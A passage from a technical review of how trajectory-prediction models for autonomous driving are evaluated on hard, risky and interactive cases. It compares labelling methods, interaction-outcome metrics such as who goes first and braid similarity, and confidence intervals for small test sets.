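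Sorting the test cases also revealed differences between models with the same overall error. LaneGCN, FTGN and MMTransformer all had an overall minFDE of 1.08 metres, but LaneGCN and FTGN lost more accuracy than MMTransformer on hard, long turns.

The difficulty labels are the weak point because they depend on the models under test. Adding a sixth model would change the average error and move some cases between groups. TNT's errors are much larger than the others', so they probably have the most influence on which cases count as hard. All five models share the same labels, so this comparison is fair enough, but a team testing other models would get different groups and couldn't compare its results directly with these.

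### Difficulty for a simple model

Makansi and colleagues measure difficulty with a Kalman filter. They run the filter on the observed part of each case, compare its forecast with the true future and rank the cases by the error. The 1%, 2% and 3% of cases with the largest errors form their tail sets. The ranking requires the true future, but it is the same for every predictor.

Makansi and colleagues applied this method to ETH-UCY, a standard collection of five pedestrian scenes. As in recorded driving, most cases are easy to extrapolate, and the harder ones form a long, thin tail. In one case from the tail, a pedestrian turns right to get around a group standing in the way. For another experiment, they divided the filter's errors into bands and merged all those above a certain error, because some bands would otherwise have held a single case.

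TrajNet++ uses some of the same recordings, yet only 23% of its real test cases are linear. This is partly because its selection favoured interacting cases, and perhaps partly because half a metre is a strict limit for a forecast of almost five seconds.

The table gives minFDE in metres on ETH-UCY. The second predictor is Trajectron++, a neural network from 2020, with a different method of producing several possible futures. The third adds a training step that makes the network represent difficult cases similarly, so that it can learn from what they have in common.

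| Predictor | All cases | Worst 3% | Worst 2% | Worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.41 | 1.42 | 1.51 | 1.23 |
| Modified version | 0.32 | 1.07 | 1.13 | 0.87 |
| Modified version with extra training step | 0.32 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.71 |

The extra training step leaves the overall error at 0.32 metres but reduces the error on the worst 1% by 18%. The reduction is only 9% on the worst 2% and 4% on the worst 3%. All three figures are correct, but reporting only one could make the method look either impressive or marginal.

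Trajectron++ also has a lower error on the worst 1% than on the worst 2%. Since the larger set contains the smaller one, its error on the second-hardest percent must be around 1.8 metres, compared with 1.23 metres on the hardest. The cases where a Kalman filter makes its largest errors are evidently not the ones where a neural network does. This is plausibly because someone who has already started a wide turn will end up far from a straight-line forecast, while a network can learn to continue the curve.

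Some cases in the tail may be nearly unpredictable. Makansi and colleagues show a pedestrian who unexpectedly turns back, and note that neither their method nor others can model such behaviour. A high error on such cases is a poor measure of a predictor's quality. The filter's error, like any displacement error, also does not measure danger.

### Collision risk

To find dangerous cases, *SAIL* ranks them by time-to-collision, which is how long two road users would take to collide if both kept their current velocity. It uses the inverse, so that higher values mean more risk:

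risk = closing speed / distance

If a car is 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, the time-to-collision is 2 seconds and the risk, its inverse, is 0.5 per second. Each case gets the highest risk value between the target and any other road user at any moment of the recording, including the forecast period. The label therefore depends on the true future but not on any predictor.

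The formula has no term for whether the two paths meet. When two cars pass each other at 50 km/h in opposite lanes, with their centres 3.5 metres apart sideways, the formula gives a risk of about 4 per second just before they pass. That corresponds to a collision in a quarter of a second, although both drivers are staying in their lanes. It is also eight times the risk the formula gives for the car closing in from behind.

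This may help explain why *SAIL*'s error in one- and two-second forecasts is slightly lower on the riskiest 1% of cases than on the riskiest 2%. The paper suggests that the top 1% includes predictable hazards, such as cars following each other closely in steady traffic.

*SAIL* compares its own predictor with Q-EANet, a model from 2024, on nuScenes. These are the minFDE values, in metres, for six-second forecasts:

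| Risk band | Q-EANet | SAIL | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 1% | 1.65 | 1.50 | 9% |
| Riskiest 2% | 1.80 | 1.70 | 6% |
| Riskiest 5% | 1.45 | 1.40 | 3% |
| Remaining 95% | 0.86 | 0.79 | 8% |

The SAIL predictor's advantage is slightly larger on risky cases than on ordinary ones at the 1% cut-off, but less than half as large at the 5% cut-off. On the riskiest 2% of cases, Q-EANet has a slightly lower minADE than SAIL, at 1.25 metres against 1.28. The evidence that SAIL is especially good in risky situations is therefore rather weak, though it seems to be the better predictor in general.

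The paper's best-known figure, a 28.8% reduction in error on the hardest 1% of cases, comes from a different comparison. That comparison is against another model, uses two-second forecasts, and defines the hardest cases as those with the highest prediction error. *SAIL* also found almost no overlap between hard cases and risky ones. The top 5% by prediction error and the top 5% by collision risk had an overlap of 1.4%, measured as the number of cases in both sets divided by the number in either.

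An overlap of 1.4% is less than chance would produce. In a test set of 1,000 cases, each tail set would have 50. Two unrelated sets of that size would share 2.5 cases on average, while a 1.4% overlap means sharing about 1.4. For the top 20%, the measured overlap was 10.7%, compared with 11.1% expected by chance. So on this dataset, knowing that a case is hard to predict is practically no help in judging whether it is risky by *SAIL*'s measure. A predictor that improves on one tail set may not have improved on the other.

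*SAIL*'s third measure combines the sharpest change in acceleration with the fastest rate of turning. The paper uses it to sort cases into abrupt acceleration, abrupt braking, abrupt lane changes, sharp turns and normal driving. The top 5% of cases by this measure overlap with each of the other two tail sets by around 5%, about twice what chance would give. These categories are easier to interpret than a percentile, and they also give a clearer result. On abrupt lane changes, SAIL's final error is 1.41 metres, 14% lower than Q-EANet's.

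### Features of the observed movement

A car on the road has to recognize a rare situation before the true future is known. In *Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving*, Rao, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore compute their features from the observed movement alone, which lasts two seconds on nuScenes.

Some features describe how the target moves: how much its speed and heading fluctuate, how sharply its path bends, and how irregular its speed is over time, as in stop-and-go traffic. Others describe its surroundings, including the inverse time-to-collision with the most threatening neighbour, the amount by which a gap falls short of a safe distance, the number of road users nearby, and how unsteadily they move. A small neural network combines these features into one number, the tail index, which is higher for more unusual cases.

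The features are easy to interpret, and computing them doesn't require running a predictor. But an uneventful history can precede a dangerous event. For example, a parked car that is about to pull out has been still for two seconds, so every feature of its own movement is zero. A label based only on the past will miss such cases. Using the future to assign the label will catch them, but too late to help the car making the prediction.

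The index depends more on the model than its components do, because Rao and colleagues train it to follow the predictor's errors. The published formula may not achieve this, because it sorts the index values and the errors separately before comparing them, and so checks only that the two lists contain similar numbers. If two cases had errors of 1 and 5 metres and index values of 5 and 1, this part of the training would treat them as a perfect match, although the index ranks them in the wrong order.

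Recognizing that a situation is unusual also isn't enough to predict what will happen next. In one failure that Rao and colleagues describe, a car stood at an angle as if about to back into a parking space. Their model detected the odd position and predicted that the car would reverse, but the car moved forward. For their main results on hard cases, Rao and colleagues ranked cases by error instead of using the features.

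### The tested model's own worst cases

For each predictor, Rao and colleagues ranked all the nuScenes cases by its error and kept the worst 1% to 5%. Their predictor, SAML, had a minFDE of 14.72 metres on its worst 1%, compared with 18.47 metres for the runner-up, AMD, on its own worst 1%. Over all cases, the two were nearly equal, at 2.34 and 2.39 metres.

They chose this method because a tail set taken from one fixed baseline inherits that baseline's peculiarities. This is a fair objection. But when each predictor brings its own tail set, the predictors no longer face the same test, as an invented example with four cases and errors in metres shows:

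| Case | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian steps into the road | 6 | 1 |
| A cyclist swerves around a car door | 5 | 1 |
| A car leaves a parking space | 1 | 9 |
| A car turns into a driveway | 1 | 8 |

A has a lower average error on its two worst cases than B does (5.5 metres against 8.5), but B forecasts the pedestrian and the cyclist to within a metre, while A gets both badly wrong. The averages measure how large each predictor's worst errors are. They can't be used to tell which predictor would do better in a particular situation, because they aren't based on the same cases.

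*SAIL* also reports results of this kind and describes the method as "model-agnostic". This is true in the sense that the method does not use one model to choose the cases for all the others, but the cases still depend entirely on the model being tested.

One remedy is to pool every predictor's worst cases and score each predictor on the whole pool. In the example, A then averages 3.25 metres and B 4.75, and the rows for the pedestrian and the cyclist remain visible. The pool still changes whenever someone adds a predictor, as Chen and colleagues' difficulty groups do.

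Using one neural network to choose the hard cases for every model can put models related to that network at a disadvantage. *SAIL* measures prediction error with Trajectron++, and two of the competing methods in its comparison are modified versions of Trajectron++. These two probably share some of its weaknesses, so they are likely to do worse on a test set made up of its failures. A Kalman filter is more neutral because none of the competing networks is derived from it.

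### Groups that nobody has labelled

Rules and risk formulas can only find the kinds of case that someone has thought of. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when an important kind is missing. They use the term "hidden stratification" for when one label covers several distinct kinds of case and a model does badly on a kind that has no label of its own. They found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets and tried three ways of finding such subsets.

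In the first method, an expert lists the subtypes in advance and labels the test images by subtype. One model detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 in the neck of the thigh bone. The method works only for subtypes the expert thinks of.

Another way is to have an expert look for patterns in the model's mistakes. A radiologist did this for a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The team then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set as with or without a drain, and scored the model by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random image with the condition above a random one without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without, who were untreated and whose lives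 were at risk. The overall score mostly reflected treated patients because 80% of the cases had a drain.

The third way is to have an algorithm find the groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took the model's internal representation of each image, a long list of numbers, and used k-means clustering to group images with similar numbers. They then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. This worked well for collapsed lungs, where 84% of the images in the low-error cluster had a drain, compared with 17% in the high-error one. It largely failed on bone and joint X-rays. Images with metal implants, which the model did especially well on, made up 26% of one cluster and 29% of the other.

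Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, used an algorithm to divide images into fifteen groups based on the tested model's predictions and features from CLIP, a general-purpose image network. The method needed the correct diagnoses only to measure accuracy within the groups, not to form them.

A check of the method used X-rays with fake hospital tags added in a way that misled the model. The algorithm had no information about the tags, but it found groups of images on which they had lowered the model's accuracy. On unaltered chest X-rays, it found groups on which the model's accuracy was below 60%, compared with around 90% for most groups. Sorting the same images by twenty recorded attributes, including age and sex, didn't reveal any group with accuracy that low.

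The most extreme group, from a set of skin images, had 721 harmless lesions and 17 malignant ones. The model's accuracy on it was 5%, so it must have classified nearly all the harmless lesions as malignant. The model's predictions had helped to form the groups, so the algorithm may simply have put the model's false alarms together. The group could also be a real type of lesion that the model misclassifies. Someone has to look at the images to find out, and Bissoto and colleagues found that the groups in this dataset matched visible features such as colour and size.

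Trajectory researchers have so far used automatic grouping more for training than for testing. *SAIL* applies k-means to its network's representation of each trajectory and regroups the cases every five rounds of training. Its minFDE on the hardest 1% of cases depends on the number of groups, at 1.95 metres with two groups, 1.58 with five and 1.73 with seven. An evaluator who used such groups for reporting would also have to choose how many to use, and there is no correct number.

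### How much the choice of method matters

The table applies the four questions to each method.

| Method | Needs the true future? | Depends on the tested model? | Do types overlap? | What a different cut-off changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrajNet++ rules | Yes | No | Interaction subtypes do | Moves mild avoidance between "linear" and "interacting" |
| Groups of Chen and colleagues | Yes | Yes, through the average error | No | Moves cases between groups that rank the models differently |
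| Kalman filter error | Yes | No | Smaller tail sets lie inside larger ones | Changes one method's gain from 18% to 4% |
| Collision risk in *SAIL* | Yes | No | Smaller tail sets lie inside larger ones | Changes SAIL's gain from 9% to 3% |
| Tail index of Rao and colleagues | No | Yes, through training | No, each case has one score | Unknown |
| Model's own worst cases | Yes | Entirely | Smaller tail sets lie inside larger ones | Swaps second and third place between 1% and 2% |
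| Groups of Bissoto and colleagues | No | Partly, through its predictions | No | A different number of groups gives different groups |

Even when two papers use the same dataset and percentage, their tail results are not comparable unless they define the tail in the same way. Makansi and colleagues and *SAIL* both list an overall minFDE of 0.32 metres for the modified Trajectron++ on ETH-UCY. On the hardest 1% of cases, its error is 0.87 metres in the first paper and 2.54 metres in the second. The main difference is that the first paper selects hard cases using a Kalman filter, while the second uses a neural network's errors. The benefit of the extra training step also drops from 18% in the first paper to 8% in the second.

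The safest labels for comparing predictors are those assigned before the models are run, such as labels based on geometric rules, collision risk or the error of a Kalman filter. These labels have to use what actually happened next. That is acceptable in a test, but the results only cover situations where something unusual did happen, so they don't show how often a predictor raises a false alarm. A model's own worst cases and automatically discovered groups are more useful to developers looking for failures they haven't thought of. After finding a failure, such as one involving cyclists who swerve around car doors, developers can write a rule for that situation and test every predictor on new recordings that fit the rule.

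## Measuring whether the interaction itself was predicted correctly

Sorting test cases into types shows which situations a predictor handles badly. But if the score within each type is still the distance between predicted and actual trajectories, it may not show whether the predictor correctly predicted who goes first, the part of an interaction that matters most to a planner.

Suppose cars A and B approach a crossing on different roads, and A goes first. The table compares two forecasts for the moment when A is 4 metres past the point where their paths cross and B is 4 metres short of it.

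| | Car A | Car B | Final error per car | Goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 4 m past | 4 m short | | A |
| Forecast 1 | 12 m past | 12 m short | 8 m | A |
| Forecast 2 | 4 m short | 4 m past | 8 m | B |

Forecast 1 makes the gap between the cars too large, but a planner using it would still plan for B to give way. Forecast 2 predicts that the wrong car will give way. Grouping this case under a "crossing" type doesn't distinguish the forecasts, since both raise the type's average error by the same amount. *Mode Collapse Happens* (Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a three-car example, then scores the interaction outcome directly. Most earlier work relied on joint errors and collision counts, which only partly solve the problem.

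### Joint errors

Weng and colleagues use JADE and JFDE to mean joint ADE and joint FDE, which score everyone in a scene on the same predicted future. The gap between joint and separate scores grows with the size of the crowd. Weng and colleagues tested AgentFormer, a 2021 neural network that forecasts everyone in a scene together, and allowed it twenty guesses. In a scene with 1.4 pedestrians on average, its ADE was 0.45 metres scored separately and 0.48 metres scored jointly. In one with 25.7 pedestrians, its ADE was 0.25 metres scored separately and 0.62 metres scored jointly.

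The two scores can also rank models differently. When Weng and colleagues retrained AgentFormer to reduce the joint error as well, its JADE fell from 0.384 to 0.357 metres, but its ordinary ADE rose from 0.233 to 0.245 metres. A developer looking only at ADE would have rejected the new version. *SRA* (2026) reports the opposite for an add-on to existing predictors, which it tests on recordings of team sports. On football data, the add-on made the MID predictor more accurate for individual players but raised its JADE by about 4%.

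*A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (2026) uses another joint measure, which compares the predicted and true relative positions of each pair of vehicles. Suppose two cars are in the same lane. If the forecast places both 3 metres too far forward, the error is zero because the gap between them is right. If it places one 3 metres too far forward and the other 3 metres too far back, the error is 6 metres. The measure is useful for merging and following, where the gap matters more than each car's exact location.

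None of these measures distinguishes the two forecasts in the crossing example. Both have a joint final error of 8 metres and a relative position error of about 11.3 metres, because they are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions. The measures in Waymo's 2025 challenge for interacting pairs don't directly check who goes first either. Zhou and colleagues list them as joint versions of ADE, FDE and the precision score borrowed from object detection.

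### Collisions between predicted paths

TrajNet++, the pedestrian benchmark with rules for sorting interactions, also introduced two collision measures. In each case, Kothari and colleagues check the predicted path of the primary pedestrian against two sets of paths:

- Predicted collisions (Col-I) are the percentage of cases in which it collides with a neighbour's predicted path.
- Ground-truth collisions (Col-II) are the percentage in which it collides with a neighbour's true path.

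The table gives some of their 2020 results for interacting pedestrians, with one forecast per case. Social Force and ORCA are hand-written models that steer simulated people around each other. The other two interaction models are neural networks. The attention network receives the neighbours' positions, while D-Grid receives a grid of their velocities relative to the primary pedestrian.

| Predictor | ADE | FDE | Predicted collisions | Ground-truth collisions |
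|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 0.87 m | 1.69 m | 16.2% | 22.1% |
| Social Force | 0.89 m | 1.53 m | 0% | 13.1% |
| ORCA | 0.68 m | 1.40 m | 0% | 15.0% |
| Attention network | 0.56 m | 1.21 m | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| D-Grid | 0.56 m | 1.22 m | 5.4% | 13.0% |

The two neural networks have almost identical displacement errors, but the attention network predicts collisions in 9.0% of cases and D-Grid in 5.4%. Kothari and colleagues trained each network five times, and the rates varied by only about 0.3 percentage points between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. They attribute it to the relative velocities, which distinguish a person two metres ahead who is approaching, and so requires a reaction, from one at the same spot who is walking away.

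Predicted-collision rates varied even more in their tests on simulated crowds, where four networks had the same final error of 0.52 metres but collision rates from 3.7% to 11.7%. In another test on simulated crowds, a change to D-Grid's training cut its predicted-collision rate from 11.9% to 2.2%, while its final error fell by only one centimetre.

### Why zero collisions does not make a forecast right

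Social Force and ORCA predicted no collisions because Kothari and colleagues tuned them to minimise error while avoiding all collisions. Their predicted paths still ran into the neighbours' true paths about as often as the neural networks' predictions did, and both models had larger displacement errors than the networks.

For example, a woman walking north meets a man walking south, and each steps to their own right to let the other pass. A predictor has each step to their own left instead. The predicted paths don't collide, so the case adds nothing to the predicted-collision rate. But the woman's predicted path is on the same side as the man's true path, and a robot that relied on the forecast would expect free space on the wrong side. The ground-truth measure would probably catch this error, but it could miss others. If the predictor had the woman stop three metres before the man reached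 her, her path might avoid both his predicted path and his true one, and the forecast would still be wrong.

A training method can reduce predicted collisions without predicting more accurately where people end up. *Social NCE* (Liu, Yan and Alahi, 2020) trained networks to distinguish a person's true future position from invented positions right beside other people. On TrajNet++, this lowered the predicted-collision rate of a network much like D-Grid from 5.49% to 4.59%, while its final error stayed at 1.22 metres. In the collision-avoidance cases, the rate fell from 12.92% to 10.42%, and the final error stayed at 1.33 metres. Liu and colleagues suspect that their method adjusts paths locally without changing the overall pattern. If they are right, a forecast in which the wrong person gives way would usually keep that mistake and only leave more room between the two people.

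The correct collision rate is sometimes above zero. Weng and colleagues count a collision when two paths come within 20 centimetres of each other. By that rule, 2.1% of the pedestrians in the recording of their most crowded scene collide. *SRA* omits collision rates because players in basketball, soccer and football often make contact.

Collision rates from different papers are also hard to compare because researchers count different things. Kothari and colleagues count the cases in which the primary pedestrian collides, Weng and colleagues count every pedestrian who collides, and *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* counts scenes with at least one pair too close together. If two of the ten cars in a scene overlap in a forecast, the collision rate is 20% when counted by car and 100% when counted by scene.

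Joint errors and collision rates can move in opposite directions. Weng and colleagues retrained a second pedestrian predictor, View Vertically, to reduce its joint error. Its JADE fell from 0.408 to 0.392 metres, but it predicted more collisions under both of the researchers' counting methods.

### Scoring who goes first

In *Categorical Traffic Transformer*, Chen, Tonkens and Pavone (2023) scored interaction outcomes by how two road users rotate around each other. Suppose car A is driving north and car B east towards the same crossing, each 20 metres away. Seen from B, A is to the south-east. If A goes first, it passes in front of B, so the direction from B to A turns anticlockwise, through east to north-east. If B goes first, the direction turns clockwise, through south to south-west.

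To compute the label, call the direction from one car to the other θ₁ at the first time step, θ₂ at the second, and so on, and add up the changes:

total rotation = (θ₂ − θ₁) + (θ₃ − θ₂) + … + (θₙ − θₙ₋₁)

A negative total means the pair rotates clockwise, and a positive total means it rotates anticlockwise. Chen, Tonkens and Pavone also used a "static" label for pairs that barely rotate. They labelled all pairs of road users in a scene and measured how often the most likely forecast had the same label as the recording. AgentFormer's forecasts matched for 82% of pairs on nuScenes but only 42% on Waymo. Their own model's forecasts matched for 89% on nuScenes and 79% on Waymo.

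Hugenholtz and colleagues object that figures like AgentFormer's depend too much on the dataset. Most pairs of cars in a scene don't interact, so a score over all pairs has the same weakness as an average displacement error over all cases. They therefore kept the rotation idea but applied it only to pairs competing for the same space.

### From 16,756 pairs to 41

The nuScenes training and validation data contain 16,756 pairs of vehicles that appear in a recording at the same time. Hugenholtz and colleagues compared the complete paths in each pair, ignoring timing at first. Two cars share a path wherever one drives within 1.5 metres of a place the other has been or will be. A pair counted as safety-critical if it met two conditions:

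- Neither car was on the shared part of the path at the start, but both reached it later. This excludes cars that follow each other from the beginning and cars that pass in separate lanes. It left 730 pairs.
- The two cars reached the shared part no more than 6 seconds apart. This left 351 pairs, or 2.1% of the original number.

The remaining pairs are mostly merging and crossing interactions. Only 41 of the 351 pairs are in the validation set, which AgentFormer hadn't trained on, so every percentage below is quite uncertain.

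For these pairs, Hugenholtz and colleagues dropped the "static" label, so every forecast is labeled with one car or the other going first. They argue that any fixed threshold for "static" would depend on the shape of the road and the length of the forecast. But dropping the label makes some of the remaining labels nearly meaningless. If a predictor forecasts that both cars will stop short of the crossing, the total rotation may be only a few degrees, and the car that stops closer to the crossing may count as going first.

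### The last moment when either car could go first

Predicting which car crosses first is trivial once one is already in the crossing, so Hugenholtz and colleagues worked out when each outcome became inevitable. At every time step, they kept both cars on their true paths and simulated car A accelerating while B brakes, and the reverse. If neither simulation ends in a collision, either car can still go first. Once only one simulation avoids a collision, the order is settled.

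They scored forecasts only up to the last moment when both outcomes were possible, and no earlier than one forecast length before it. At each time step in that interval, they asked three questions about the predicted futures, using "mode" as their word for an interaction outcome:

- The mode is correct if the most likely future has the same car going first as the recording.
- The mode is covered if at least one of the predicted futures does.
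- Mode collapse occurs if an outcome is still possible but appears in none of the predicted futures.

Collapse doesn't depend on which outcome occurred. In one nuScenes scene, AgentFormer predicted five futures at each of 11 time steps while either of two cars could still go first. At nine of these steps, all five futures had the same car going first. That car did go first, so the mode was correct and covered, but the forecasts were still collapsed because they left out the other order. At the other two steps, the futures included both orders, but AgentFormer gave the wrong one the highest probability. The collapse rate for this pair is therefore 9/11, or 82%.

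### How AgentFormer compared with constant velocity

Hugenholtz and colleagues compared AgentFormer's 6-second forecasts with those of the constant-velocity baseline and an "oracle". The oracle receives the true paths of all the cars but not their speeds. It simulates combinations of braking, accelerating and holding speed, discards those with collisions, and keeps the five with the highest average speed.

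| | AgentFormer | Constant velocity | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode correct | 74.0% | 80.6% | 86.0% |
| Mode covered | 89.3% | 80.6% | 100% |
| Mode collapse | 69.8% | 100% | 18.6% |
| Pairs correct from the start of scoring | 56.1% | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Pairs wrong at the last moment | 9.8% | 2.4% | 0% |

The first three rows are percentages of time steps and the last two are percentages of the 41 pairs. Random guessing would get the order right half the time.

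The constant-velocity baseline, which ignores other cars, correctly predicted which car would go first more often than AgentFormer did. With 3-second forecasts, the baseline was still more accurate, at 87.0% against 83.4%. Hugenholtz and colleagues conclude that the order usually follows from the cars' current speed and direction. This is plausible, since a driver who means to give way often slows down early, and the baseline then predicts that the other car will arrive first.

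AgentFormer's advantage is that it can predict alternative futures. Its coverage was 89.3%, meaning that at least one of its five futures had the right order at that share of time steps. The baseline predicts only one future, so its collapse rate is 100% by definition. But a predictor could get 100% coverage and no collapse by always returning one future for each possible order, without indicating which order was more likely. Coverage is therefore informative only alongside the mode-correct rate or the probabilities.

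The collapse rate of 69.8% is probably less serious than it sounds. It may be reasonable for a predictor to omit an outcome that is physically possible but very unlikely, such as a car on a side road accelerating to get in front of a fast car on the main road. Hugenholtz and colleagues found that AgentFormer's collapse rate rose as the deciding moment approached, when the alternative was usually becoming less likely, and they consider most of these cases harmless.

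The last row of the table is more worrying. Just before the order became inevitable, AgentFormer's most likely future had the wrong car going first in 4 of the 41 pairs. In 2 of the 41, none of its five futures had the right order.

AgentFormer had the lowest joint minFDE, at 6.48 metres, compared with 8.41 for the oracle and 9.04 for constant velocity, although the oracle covered every true outcome. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because Hugenholtz and colleagues computed the distances over all scenes in the validation set but the outcomes over the 41 pairs. AgentFormer also had five attempts to the baseline's one. When they scored only the most likely future, the baseline had a slightly lower ADE, at 3.64 metres against 3.88.

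### Limits of the outcome test

AgentFormer was four years old when Hugenholtz and colleagues tested it. They also ran the published version of a newer model, Categorical Traffic Transformer, but couldn't reproduce its reported results. All of its predicted futures were identical and some forecasts were missing, so its mode-correct rate of 49.3% is weak evidence of how well the design works. The study is good evidence that a neural network can do worse than a constant-velocity model on this measure, but not that today's best predictors would.

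The simulated alternatives limit braking and acceleration to 1.47 metres per second squared, a limit meant for passenger comfort. A car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 34 metres to stop at that rate, but only about 7 metres if the driver brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. The test can therefore treat an outcome as settled when an emergency manoeuvre could still change it, and it excludes forecasts made during those last seconds.

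Having only two outcomes also hides how close the cars came to colliding. A car that crosses half a second before another gets the same label as one that crosses five seconds before it, though the first is a near miss. The label also doesn't depend on whether the predicted paths collide, so a forecast in which one car clips the other can still count as correct. Reporting a collision count alongside the outcome would reveal such errors.

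Another problem is that busy scenes allow many combinations of labels. Five cars form ten pairs, and if either car in each pair could go first, there are up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Some contain labels that contradict each other, but far more than five combinations remain. Hugenholtz and colleagues say this is why even the oracle had a collapse rate of 18.6%.

That may be only part of the explanation, because their measure checks each pair separately. Two futures could be enough for many scenes, one with the cars in some order and one with that order reversed. The oracle keeps the five fastest combinations instead of the five most varied, which probably accounts for some of its collapse. A fixed number of futures does constrain a planner that must account for which outcomes occur together, but a high collapse rate doesn't by itself show that the predictor was allowed too few futures.

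### A newer measure based on braids

*Future-Interactions-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Braid Theory* (Azevedo, Sabatini and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that also works for more than two road users. It treats each road user's path through time as a strand and uses braid theory, which describes how strands pass over and under each other.

In the example with A driving north and B driving east, the label from A's viewpoint depends on where B is when A draws level with it, measured along A's direction of travel. If B is on the left, it hasn't reached A's road and A goes first. If B is on the right, it has crossed ahead of A. If A never draws level, the label is "no crossing". A second label comes from B's viewpoint, because different manoeuvres can look the same from one vehicle's viewpoint.

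Braid similarity is the share of these labels that a joint forecast gets right, among road users within 50 metres of each other. If a model predicts several futures, it receives the score of the best one. QCNet, a neural network from 2023, scored 0.860 on Waymo's interactive scenes with its most likely future and 0.951 with the best of six. Taking the best of several futures therefore inflates scores on this measure too.

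Azevedo and colleagues then trained QCNet to predict the labels along with the paths. The score for the most likely future rose to 0.870, while the best-of-six score barely changed, reaching 0.952. The joint minFDE fell by 21 centimetres, from 4.53 to 4.32 metres. The best-of-six labels improved in only about 2% of scenes, where the error fell by as much as 1.54 metres. Even if it had fallen that much in all of those scenes, they would account for only about 3 of the 21 centimetres. Most of the reduction must have come from scenes in which the predicted crossings were no better than before.

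A score of 0.95 is also less impressive if most of the labels are easy to predict. Azevedo and colleagues note that crossings are rarer than non-crossings in their data, but they don't report accuracy for the two separately. Two cars can also get a crossing label while too far apart to influence each other, and the distance limit removes only some of these pairs. Hugenholtz and colleagues' path-sharing filter is stricter, and applying it first would make the braid score a better test of whether a model correctly predicts who will give way.

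## How many cases a scenario type needs

Filtering a test set down to genuine interactions leaves few cases. Hugenholtz and colleagues tested 41 pairs of vehicles. At the last moment, AgentFormer still predicted that the wrong car would go first in 4 pairs, and the constant-velocity baseline did so in 1, an apparent fourfold difference.

A different set of 41 encounters would have given different counts, a variation called sampling error. Suppose a predictor gets the order wrong in exactly 5% of all encounters of this kind. In random samples of 41, it would fail at most once 39% of the time and at least four times 15% of the time, so the same predictor could produce either result by luck. When Hugenholtz and colleagues scored 3-second forecasts instead of 6-second ones, AgentFormer failed on 5 pairs and the baseline on 3.

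### Confidence intervals for a failure rate

A confidence interval is a range that, over repeated samples, contains the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%. If a predictor fails in k of n cases, its observed failure rate is p = k / n, and the textbook interval is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error

The formula assumes that observed rates from repeated samples would form a symmetrical bell curve around the true rate, an approximation based on the central limit theorem (CLT). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended it for tests of language models. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, objected that many such tests are too small for it. The same arithmetic applies outside language models to any outcome that is either a success or a failure.

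Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions, for which they knew the true success rate, and counted how often each kind of interval contained that rate. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. This interval does worst when failures are rare. The bell curve it is based on then fits poorly, because a rate can't fall below zero, and a sample with unusually few failures also makes the standard error too small.

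The Wilson interval avoids this by taking the standard error from each possible true rate instead of from the observed one. It keeps every true rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed rate. With z = 1.96, this works out as

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For 4 failures in 41 pairs, the centre is 13.2% and the half-width 9.3 percentage points, so the interval runs from 3.9% to 22.5%.

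The exact interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is the true failure rate at which the probability of 4 or fewer failures is 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which the probability of 4 or more is 2.5%. The table below compares the three methods on the 41 pairs. The last column is for the oracle, which had no failures.

| Method | AgentFormer, 4 of 41 | Constant velocity, 1 of 41 | Oracle, 0 of 41 |
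|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.7% to 18.8% | −2.3% to 7.2% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 3.9% to 22.5% | 0.4% to 12.6% | 0% to 8.6% |
| Exact | 2.7% to 23.1% | 0.1% to 12.9% | 0% to 8.6% |

With one failure, the textbook interval includes negative failure rates, which are impossible. With no failures, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that 41 correct forecasts are enough to prove the oracle never fails.

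The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever the true rate, but it is usually wider than necessary, and Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson's. Either is fine here. By both methods, a true failure rate of 5% or 10% is compatible with AgentFormer's result and with the baseline's, so these 41 pairs can't show which predictor fails less often at the last moment. Comparing the predictors pair by pair is a more sensitive test, but a difference of three failures is too small for that test to show which is better either.

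Intervals also help check the scenario labels. Gadzhiev and Morochko (2026), in *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency*, sorted Argoverse 2 cases into five motion types with a geometric rule, then plotted 100 random cases of each type to look for mistakes. They found 3 wrong labels among the turns, which gives a Wilson interval of 1.0% to 8.5% for the error rate. They found none in the other four types, but the interval for each still reaches 3.7%.

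### When there are no failures

A simple approximation covers the case of no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three, under which the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n after n cases without a failure. For the oracle's 41 pairs, that is 7.3%. The table has 8.6% because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% at the upper end.

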